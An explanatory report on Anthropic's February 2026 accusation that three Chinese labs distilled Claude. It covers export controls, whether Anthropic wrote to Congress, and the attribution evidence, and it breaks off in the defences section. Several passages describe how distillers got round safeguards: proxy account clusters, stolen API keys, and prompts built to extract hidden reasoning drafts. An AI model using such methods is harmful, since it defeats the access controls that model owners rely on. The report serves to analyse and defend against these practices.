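# Anthropic's February 2026 statement on Chinese distillation of Claude and its requests to Congress

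## What are distillation and chip export controls?

Distillation is the training of one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chip export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. In a post on its website, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) and argued that the episode strengthened the case for the chip controls.

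### How distillation works

A language model such as Claude writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training, determine which token comes next. To distil such a model, a developer writes many prompts that cover the skill it wants to copy. A program sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and stores the answers. The developer discards the bad answers and trains the weaker model, the "student", on the rest.

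Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traced the technique to Google researchers, who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, from 2021 to 2023. In the 2015 version, the student model learned from the teacher model's full set of probabilities. Given a photograph of a wolf, a teacher might assign 90% to "wolf", 9% to "husky" and almost nothing to "teapot", which gives the student more information than the label "wolf" alone. Companies that sell access to language models mostly return only text, so distillation by outsiders now largely means using the teacher to generate text on which to train the student.

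To see how a developer can use that text, suppose the student is poor at calculating shop prices. The developer asks the teacher what a customer pays for an $80 coat after a 15% discount, with a 10% sales tax on the reduced price.

The simplest way to use the teacher's reply is to train the student to imitate it. In this example, the teacher writes that $80 less 15% is $68, and that tax brings the total to $74.80. During training, the student is given the question and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program adjusts the student's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token the teacher wrote, then moves on to the next token. After training on many thousands of question-and-answer pairs, the student produces similar answers to new questions.

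A student model can learn more from written-out reasoning than from answers alone. Recent models write out long drafts of their reasoning before they answer. In the coat problem, a model might first combine the discount and tax into 5% off, get $76, then find the mistake and start again. A student trained on drafts like this learns to check its work as well as to produce the result. Companies that sell access to their models often hide the drafts or show only a summary, partly to stop rivals from collecting them.

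The teacher can also mark the student's work, providing the rewards for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. Here the developer gives the teacher a marking scheme, with one point for the correct total and one for taxing the reduced price. The student tries four times and scores 2, 2, 1 and 0. A common method compares each score with the group's average, here 1.25, and adjusts the student's parameters to make the attempts above it more likely and those below it less likely. The student needs only a single-digit score for each attempt and never sees a model answer from the teacher.

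Training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs can improve it more than reinforcement learning alone. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained several smaller models on about 800,000 samples generated largely with R1. One of them, built on a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 72.6% of the problems in a well-known American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's samples, the resulting model solved 47.0%.

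In that case, a company distilled its own model, which is routine. Small models cost less to run and respond faster, and a laboratory that has paid for a large model can transfer much of its ability to a smaller one. Toner gave the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academic researchers also distil commercial models, and the industry mostly accepts this if they are not building a competing product.

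Illicit distillation means distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use, usually through disguised access. US officials also call it "adversarial distillation". It uses the same technique as legitimate distillation and many of the same prompts. The distiller obtains the model's outputs but never its parameters, which stay on the owner's servers. For that reason, Toner told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale; it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own.

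### Who may buy access to Claude

Anthropic offers Claude as an app and through an application programming interface (API), the standard route for business customers. The API lets a customer's software send prompts to the model and receive answers without a person typing. Ordinary customers use it to run Claude inside their own products, but it also suits anyone who wants to collect millions of answers.

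Anthropic does not sell access in China, citing national security. The restriction originally depended on where a customer was based. Companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not buy the service, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could.

Anthropic closed that route on 4 September 2025 with a rule based on ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled, through its ownership, from a country where Anthropic does not sell. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from such countries. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company is barred even if it has no staff or customers in China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data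 or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their employees would prefer. It also warned, more than five months before it accused anyone by name, that such firms could use Claude to advance their own AI "through techniques like distillation".

The ownership test was new, but Anthropic already refused customers based in China, and OpenAI's ChatGPT was unavailable there. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstated the change by calling it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

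### DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax

All three companies make a practice of releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, set up DeepSeek in 2023. As of late November 2026, DeepSeek's newest model was V4.1-Flash-1017, an October update that the company advertised as faster and less wordy than the previous version, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

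Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up also founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. It unveiled the newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and made it available for download in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

MiniMax is a Shanghai company whose shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. It launched its newest model, M4, on 3 December 2026. Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reported that M4 led other Chinese open models on 27 of the 30 scores MiniMax published but trailed the best closed foreign models.

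### What the chip controls restrict

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors running together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs the great majority of the plants that can make them. This concentration makes the supply easier for Washington to control. Ten thousand processors are also much harder to move than an algorithmic secret, which, Toner pointed out, may amount to a few sentences that a researcher can carry to the next employer.

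The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. It introduced them in their present form on 7 October 2022. Anyone needs a licence from the bureau to ship a sufficiently powerful AI chip to China, and for most of the time since then the bureau has refused applications by default. The rules also cover chips made outside the United States if their makers rely on American technology, as practically all makers of advanced chips do.

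The bureau determines whether a chip is "sufficiently powerful" by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. In October 2023 it set the main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800 (990 × 16), more than three times the threshold. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion and scores about 2,400.

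The 2022 controls applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at passing data to one another, so Nvidia slowed the connection and sold Chinese customers the H800, which kept most of the H100's processing power. These sales were legal until Washington revised the rules in October 2023. Since then, it has both tightened and loosened the controls. In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, and a January 2026 rule made it possible to license sales of the stronger H200.

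Chinese developers have had to design around the shortage. MiniMax built M4 to need less high-bandwidth memory and to run on Chinese processors, including Huawei's, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). In its coverage of the launch, Caixin described investors' worries that Chinese AI companies were short of computing power. Both reports suggest that chips were still a constraint four years after the controls began, and that the controls have given Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had.

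The same bureau keeps the Entity List, which names specific organisations. An exporter needs a licence to send them American goods or technology, often including items that other Chinese buyers can order freely, and the bureau often denies the application. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In January 2025 the bureau added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models that competes with the three companies Anthropic later accused.

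Officials have given more than one purpose for the controls. In October 2022 the bureau spoke mainly of weapons, military modernisation and surveillance. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had set a wider goal, saying that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips and similar technologies. Anthropic supports the controls on both grounds. It wrote in September 2025 that they should prevent authoritarian states from developing AI that could threaten national security, and in February 2026 that they help to maintain America's lead. Whether the controls succeed depends on which goal is used to judge them, because they could keep the best chips out of Chinese weapons laboratories and still fail to hold back Chinese chatbots.

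### Why DeepSeek R1 raised doubts

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). In DeepSeek's tests of mathematics and programming, R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Anyone could download R1 for free.

The reported cost caused as much surprise as the performance. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and said that V3's main training run had used 2,048 H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $5.6 million, a small fraction of what people thought American companies were spending. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value.

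More than two years after the first rules, DeepSeek, a Chinese company with second-rate chips, was a few months behind, which looked like failure to anyone who judged the controls by America's lead. Some critics concluded that clever engineering could make up for missing hardware. Others thought the controls had backfired by forcing DeepSeek to become more efficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that he pressed for technological sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's success.

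R1 was weaker evidence against the controls than it first appeared. The H800 existed because of a gap in the 2022 rules, and Chinese companies could buy it legally for much of 2023, so R1 showed little about what they could do under the tighter rules that followed. The $5.6 million covered only one training run. DeepSeek had said it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

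Distillation was another possible explanation for the speed of DeepSeek's progress. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models.

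## Did Anthropic write to the House in February 2026?

OpenAI repeated that charge to Congress in 2025 and again in a memo of 12 February 2026. Anthropic published its post accusing the three Chinese companies eleven days after the memo. No letter from Anthropic to a House committee in February 2026 has been found, though people sometimes describe the post as a letter to the House. The committee most likely to have received such a letter cited only the post. Anthropic may still have contacted members of Congress privately.

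### OpenAI's memo of 12 February

OpenAI addressed its memo, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the Republican John Moolenaar chairs. OpenAI had earlier told the committee, for an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, that DeepSeek employees had got round safeguards to extract written-out reasoning from its models. OpenAI published the new memo on the day it sent it, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

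Bloomberg reviewed the memo and reported its main allegations in an article that Deccan Chronicle ran in India as *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. After reviewing accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, it concluded that they were reaching its models through third-party routers. These services forward requests under their own addresses, so OpenAI sees the router rather than the customer. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' outputs automatically, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were helping users evade its controls. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, quoted the allegation about routers directly.

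Press accounts concentrated on DeepSeek, but OpenAI's complaint was wider. Most of the illicit distillation it had observed appeared to come from China, and some from Russia. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the committee in April that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour from several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). He also highlighted OpenAI's report that distillers had changed their methods. They still collected text to train on, but now also used OpenAI's models to filter their data and to stand in for human feedback, much as the teacher in the coat example marks the student's attempts.

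OpenAI also raised national security concerns. It said that DeepSeek's chatbot censored subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, and that developers who copied a model's abilities often left out its safeguards, which could make misuse in biology or chemistry easier. OpenAI recommended that the government work with industry on norms and best practices for defending against distillation.

Neither Bloomberg nor the committee gave a count of accounts or prompts when summarising the memo, so it is hard to tell how much DeepSeek could have gained from OpenAI's models. In a statement the same day, Moolenaar called the practice part of the Chinese Communist Party's playbook, "steal, copy, and kill", and predicted that Chinese companies would go on distilling American models.

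### Google's report of the same day

Google published its own account of distillation on 12 February in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), one of its regular public reports on how hackers and others misuse AI. The company's security researchers had seen a rise in attempts to copy Gemini, Google's model, and traced them to private companies and researchers around the world. They did not name a Chinese laboratory.

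The one campaign Google described in detail involved more than 100,000 prompts, under 1% of the volume Anthropic later reported. The prompts told Gemini to think in the same language as the user's question, to try to make it output its full reasoning draft instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Its systems detected the campaign as it happened and, according to Google, protected the full drafts.

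Others soon attributed more to Google than it had written. Mahmood, citing this report, told the House committee that Google was among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation. Fox News wrote that Google had attributed the activity to "state-aligned actors" as well as private companies, but Google Threat Intelligence Group had written that it had seen no direct attacks on its models from state-backed hacking groups. The Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian groups in its report had used Gemini for other purposes, such as researching targets and writing phishing messages.

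### Anthropic's statement of 23 February

Anthropic published the February statement in the announcements section of its website and named no recipient. It called for a coordinated response from the AI industry, cloud providers and policymakers, and said it was publishing the evidence to make it "available to everyone with a stake in the outcome".

The "report first obtained by Fox News Digital" was almost certainly an advance copy of the post, rather than a separate document meant for officials. The passage Fox quoted, on how foreign laboratories could feed copied capabilities into military and surveillance systems, matches the post word for word.

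Fox also interviewed Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who made clear that the company hoped officials would read the statement. Klein suggested that naming the laboratories could prompt "thoughtful government action" or at least lead the companies to engage. Anthropic's relations with the government were tense at the time. Fox noted that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth was meeting Amodei to discuss the terms on which the military could use Claude. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not answered Fox's requests for comment when it published.

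Other outlets followed within hours. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) is time-stamped 1 p.m. in Washington. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported the accusations that day and cited a blog post, judging by the digest in GigaLaw's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Companies of Siphoning Info from Claude*. The wire story *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reported them that day too, also citing a blog post, and added that the post followed OpenAI's memo to lawmakers and made a case for chip controls. The next morning, Lichtenberg (2026) again described "a blog post on Monday" in *Fortune*.

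After describing Anthropic's claims, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "taken its complaint further" by sending a memorandum to the House committee. The reporter evidently believed that OpenAI had gone to Congress and Anthropic had not.

### What the House committee cited

If Anthropic had written to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the committee could have used the letter in its April 2026 report on how China obtains American chips and AI models. In the report's section on distillation, the committee described the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one after another, and introduced Anthropic's with the words "separately disclosed".

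The committee's footnotes are stronger evidence. For OpenAI's allegations, the committee cited the memo by its full title and date and named itself as the recipient, but for Anthropic's it cited only the 23 February post, with its web address. Elsewhere in the notes it cited two other public Anthropic web pages, the September 2025 ownership rule and the list of countries where Claude is available.

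Witnesses before Congress cited the same documents. Mahmood, testifying to the Select Committee on 16 April, reminded its members that OpenAI had "delivered a memo to this Committee", and cited Anthropic's post for the 16 million exchanges. In her Senate testimony six days later, Toner listed OpenAI's letter to the Select Committee and Anthropic's web page.

The committee probably did not receive a letter from Anthropic in February, because it did not mention one. It wanted Congress to treat illicit distillation as industrial espionage, and it had already quoted one company's message to it in support. A letter from Anthropic, which had the most detailed figures, would have helped its case. The committee could still have received one and kept it confidential.

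### The claim about the Foreign Affairs Committee

Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic both told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China on their platforms, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The article, published in April 2026 in the magazine of a professional association for security managers, doesn't give the date of these statements, name the executives or mention a letter.

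The article's writer confused two committees, which undermines this claim. The article credits the Foreign Affairs Committee with an investigative report released a week earlier and quotes from it at length, but the quotations come from the Select Committee's April report. They include a description of the "sophisticated access infrastructure" that hides where requests come from.

The sentence about the executives probably has the same origin. In its April report, the Select Committee quoted OpenAI on the "adversarial distillation activity" OpenAI had seen on its platform, most of it apparently from China, and mentioned Anthropic in the next sentence. Someone summarising that paragraph quickly could conclude that both companies had reported to the committee. The article is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic made a separate disclosure, though the company could still have met with the Foreign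 Affairs Committee.

### How three documents could become one

Anthropic did write to Congress about distillation, but in June and to the Senate. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee, sent before a hearing on AI. In the letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a newer and larger campaign and, according to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026), made specific requests of Congress.

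| Date (2026) | Author | Form | Recipient | Accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | Memo | House Select Committee | DeepSeek and other Chinese developers |
| 12 February | Google | Public report | None | Unnamed companies and researchers |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Public post | None | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Letter | Senators Scott and Warren | Alibaba |

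A "February letter from Anthropic to the House" combines pieces of three of these documents. The date and the accused companies come from Anthropic's post, the House committee from OpenAI's memo, and the letter itself from June. No one has documented how the mistake arose, but the coverage made it easy. OpenAI's memo was often called a "letter", including in the footnotes of both Toner and Mahmood, and reporters mentioned it in their stories about Anthropic. The February news story *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of using Claude* describes Anthropic's accusations and then mentions "a letter to lawmakers last week", and a reader could miss that OpenAI wrote it.

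In its June letter, Anthropic counted almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in the Alibaba campaign, close to the figure of about 24,000 it gave in February, and again argued for chip controls. These similarities could easily lead someone who half-remembers the letter to date it to February.

Careful writers distinguished Anthropic's public post from OpenAI's message to the House committee. In a later analysis, Just Security wrote that OpenAI "informed" the committee and that Anthropic "revealed" its findings. When Freifeld recounted Anthropic's earlier allegations in June, she referred to "a February posting" and mentioned no earlier letter.

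### Could there have been a private letter?

Anthropic did share information with the government in February. It wrote in the post that it was giving "relevant authorities" technical indicators, the digital traces that help others recognise the same accounts. Fox News reported that Anthropic had shared its findings with "relevant U.S. government entities". Neither phrase identifies a recipient. Technical indicators are more useful to an investigating agency than to a congressional committee, but the findings could have gone to either.

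House committees also talk to AI companies in private. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. During the investigation, which began in April, they consulted leading AI developers and held closed-door discussions with industry. The chairmen did not name the developers in their foreword. These contacts came too late to explain a February letter, but similar ones could have happened earlier without a public record.

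The June letter became public only because journalists obtained it. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported it on 24 June, two weeks after its date. A private message to a House member in February could have stayed private, so the lack of a published letter does not prove that Anthropic never sent one. The only February text from Anthropic that anyone can check is the public post, in which the company made its accusations to both policymakers and rivals.

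## What did Anthropic say the three companies did, and how did it know?

In the February statement, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges (about 79% of the total) to MiniMax, over 3.4 million (a little over 20%) to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 (about 1%) to DeepSeek. Although DeepSeek had the smallest share, Anthropic listed it first and several headlines named only DeepSeek.

The 16 million exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. One programmer using a coding assistant could produce that many in a few weeks, because the assistant sends Claude a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test. But use varied widely between accounts. Anthropic said Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic gave no account numbers for DeepSeek or MiniMax.

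### The three campaigns

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its prompts are the hardest to explain as ordinary use. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces reasoning to train on. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, as the teacher does in the coat example. It also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders.

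Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts because they shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and had coordinated timing. It thought the operators were spreading requests across accounts to get more answers and attract less attention. It then traced the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, the information sent along with a prompt.

Moonshot collected answers on a wider range of subjects: coding, data analysis, computer vision (the interpretation of images) and building agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps by operating a computer or calling other software). It used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation. Later, it concentrated on extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning. Anthropic linked the campaign to Moonshot through metadata that matched the public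 profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

MiniMax's campaign targeted Claude's ability to write software as an agent and coordinate tools. Anthropic discovered the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### How proxy services hid the traffic

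None of the three companies could buy Claude openly, so they used proxy services. These resellers work much like the routers in OpenAI's memo, forwarding customers' prompts from their own accounts, which often appear to be in countries where Anthropic does business.

The larger services spread requests over many accounts, some held with Anthropic and some with the cloud companies that also sell Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. Anthropic called these networks "hydra clusters". One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic added in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that proxy operators open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. They also use API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software reach Claude, that were stolen from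 honest customers.

This mixing makes the totals harder to interpret. If a laboratory shares a pool of accounts with hundreds of unconnected programmers, Anthropic has to decide which requests came from the laboratory, and it did not explain how it did this. It also did not say whether the network of 20,000 accounts was part of the 24,000. If it was, one reseller ran more than four-fifths of the accounts in the February statement.

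### What the attribution evidence can show

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with "high confidence", but it did not define the phrase. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, which describes how its investigators work, it says only that they identify who is responsible "where the evidence allows". For these campaigns, it relied on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

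An IP address identifies a connection to the internet. Accounts that keep using the same addresses probably have the same operator. Identifying that operator is harder, because a proxy service normally replaces its customer's address with its own. An address would point to DeepSeek only if someone there had connected without the proxy, or if Anthropic had other information about who used the address.

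The metadata is stronger evidence because it led to individuals. Anthropic did not say what kind of metadata it used, but it could include a username left in a program's settings, which a proxy might pass along with the prompt. People can fake such details, though a rival trying to implicate a laboratory would have to fake them consistently over a long campaign. The individuals could also have acted without their employer's approval. That is conceivable for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges but much less so for Moonshot's 3.4 million, which would have taken a budget and hundreds of accounts.

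Infrastructure covers the servers, networks and similar resources behind the accounts. Shared infrastructure is good evidence that accounts belong together, but it can lead investigators to the wrong company when several companies rent the same service. Anthropic later found that some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so anyone who relied on the pool alone would have blamed Alibaba for all the requests.

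Reports from partner companies are the closest thing to an independent check, because they concern activity on a different platform. But Anthropic did not name these companies or say which campaigns they had confirmed. AI companies also share technical indicators, so two companies can reach the same conclusion from the same piece of evidence.

Some corroboration of Anthropic's claims is public. Just Security treated Anthropic's findings and OpenAI's memo as parts of one pattern. The two do support each other on DeepSeek, because OpenAI had separately caught DeepSeek employees evading its access limits. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Neither accusation helps to establish what MiniMax did, and MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic.

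### MiniMax's 24-hour switch

The switch to a new Claude model is the most informative episode in the February statement because, as in an experiment, Anthropic made a change at a known time and could watch how the suspected accounts reacted.

Businesses that build products on Claude tend to test a new model before they adopt it, because prompts that worked well with the old model may not work with the new one. Thousands of unconnected customers would probably have switched gradually. If nearly half the traffic moved within a day, someone who controlled many accounts probably moved it. A fast switch is also consistent with distillation, because the developer wants outputs from the strongest available model and has no product that switching could break.

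The shift could have more innocent explanations. Some coding tools offer the newest model by default, and a reseller can change the model for all its customers with one setting. Anthropic did not publish the most useful figure for comparison, the share of ordinary traffic that moved to the new model in the same 24 hours. If a third of it moved, a shift of nearly half would not be very striking.

Even a very fast switch would not show that MiniMax was responsible. Anthropic named MiniMax based on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the campaign against MiniMax's public product plans. That check adds only a little evidence, because Chinese laboratories release models so often that a new one will follow soon after almost any burst of activity. A close match would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic gave no dates for the campaign and did not name the Claude model involved,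 so nobody outside the company can compare the two timelines.

### From queries to training

Anthropic could observe the prompts, Claude's answers and the accounts, but it could not observe the companies training on those answers, because they did that on their own computers. It inferred this training from the volume of requests, their repetitive structure and their concentration on a few valuable skills.

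Anthropic gave one example, approximating prompts it had seen many times. It instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

AI companies have reasons other than distillation to send a rival's model many similar prompts. They compare their own models with it, and their engineers may use it to write code. Comparison is a poor explanation for these campaigns, because most standard tests have at most a few thousand questions. Everyday programming could produce millions of requests, and MiniMax's traffic was mainly about programming. The published evidence of distillation is therefore strongest for DeepSeek, which asked for training material directly, and weaker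 for MiniMax, which accounted for most of the 16 million exchanges. Anthropic hedged one claim about DeepSeek, writing that the censorship prompts were "likely" meant to train its models to avoid forbidden topics.

Anthropic published no account data, request logs or campaign dates. It had a reason to withhold some of this, since distillers could use a list of the signs that expose them to avoid detection. But it has been more open about other kinds of misuse. Its September report listed web domains and a network address connected with a dating-app fraud, and gave no similar list for any distillation campaign.

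Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) appeared. A lawsuit would have given the accused companies a chance to challenge the evidence.

### Seven laboratories by September

Anthropic's September report covered campaigns it had disrupted since February and attributed them to seven laboratories based in China. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax again, along with Alibaba, which Anthropic had already accused in its June letter; Zhipu; the phone maker Xiaomi; and SenseTime, known for facial recognition. Anthropic gave counts for five of the laboratories. The daily averages below divide those counts by the number of days covered, assuming that the figures for Alibaba and Moonshot cover all of May, June and July.

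| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals do not rank the companies fairly because they cover different periods, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. In those two weeks DeepSeek sent about 80 times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is around 850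 per account in one day, more than the accounts Anthropic reported in February averaged over their whole campaigns.

Not every exchange produced a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as coming from their own models. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic said that Moonshot kept at least some of the resulting exchanges for training. Other exchanges may only have given customers better answers than Moonshot's Kimi could. Most of Zhipu's requests in one ten-day period were for Claude to clean up reasoning that the company had already collected.

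By September Anthropic also had better evidence of what the laboratories were doing with Claude's answers. SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, so some of the work that Anthropic could not see in February now passed through its systems. Another laboratory, which Anthropic did not name, sent over 12,000 requests that each tried a different way of getting at Claude's reasoning, then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. An ordinary customer would be unlikely to do that. Anthropic made a stronger claim about Alibaba, asserting that the company's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models had all learned from Claude's reasoning, but did not explain how it had established this.

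*Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) described the Chinese companies' activity as "hacking attempts". The phrase fits the stolen API keys but is misleading for the rest, since the companies mostly asked Claude questions and kept the answers.

Anthropic gave no count for MiniMax this time, but it newly alleged that MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax set up the service to collect exchanges for training. The choice of models gives that conclusion some support, though a reseller might also offer only American models because Chinese customers can easily buy domestic ones elsewhere. Anthropic did not say how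 it had linked the shell company to MiniMax.

SenseTime bought some of its Claude transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services that recorded their users' conversations. Counts of a laboratory's own requests do not include these conversations, and banning the laboratory's accounts does not stop it from buying them.

### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

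The three companies had not answered Fox News, and they had made no public response when TechInformed reported on the February statement. Alibaba was also silent at first when Anthropic accused it in June. It had not answered the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published.

In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its main model. The Chinese government rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

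The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, after several US agencies issued an advisory about Chinese distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Anthropic published its seven-laboratory report the next day. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) covered both the ministry's rejection of the American officials' claims and Anthropic's new allegations about the handling of Chinese users' data.

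Distillation is common, as the ministry said and as Anthropic had already said in February. Anthropic objected to the false accounts, the evasion of its regional restrictions and the copying of a competitor, and defending the technique does not address those objections.

Outside critics had a stronger point about evidence. In July, researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the American claims about Moonshot's new model lacked evidence. Anthropic's public case against Moonshot in February had been a few sentences long and included no data. Other critics were less independent. Tian Feng, whom *Global Times* quoted as an expert in June, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" from Chinese competitors. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later.

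### Anthropic's defences

In February Anthropic described four kinds of defence:

- It had built classifiers, programs that pick out suspicious requests, and tools that recognise when many accounts are acting together.
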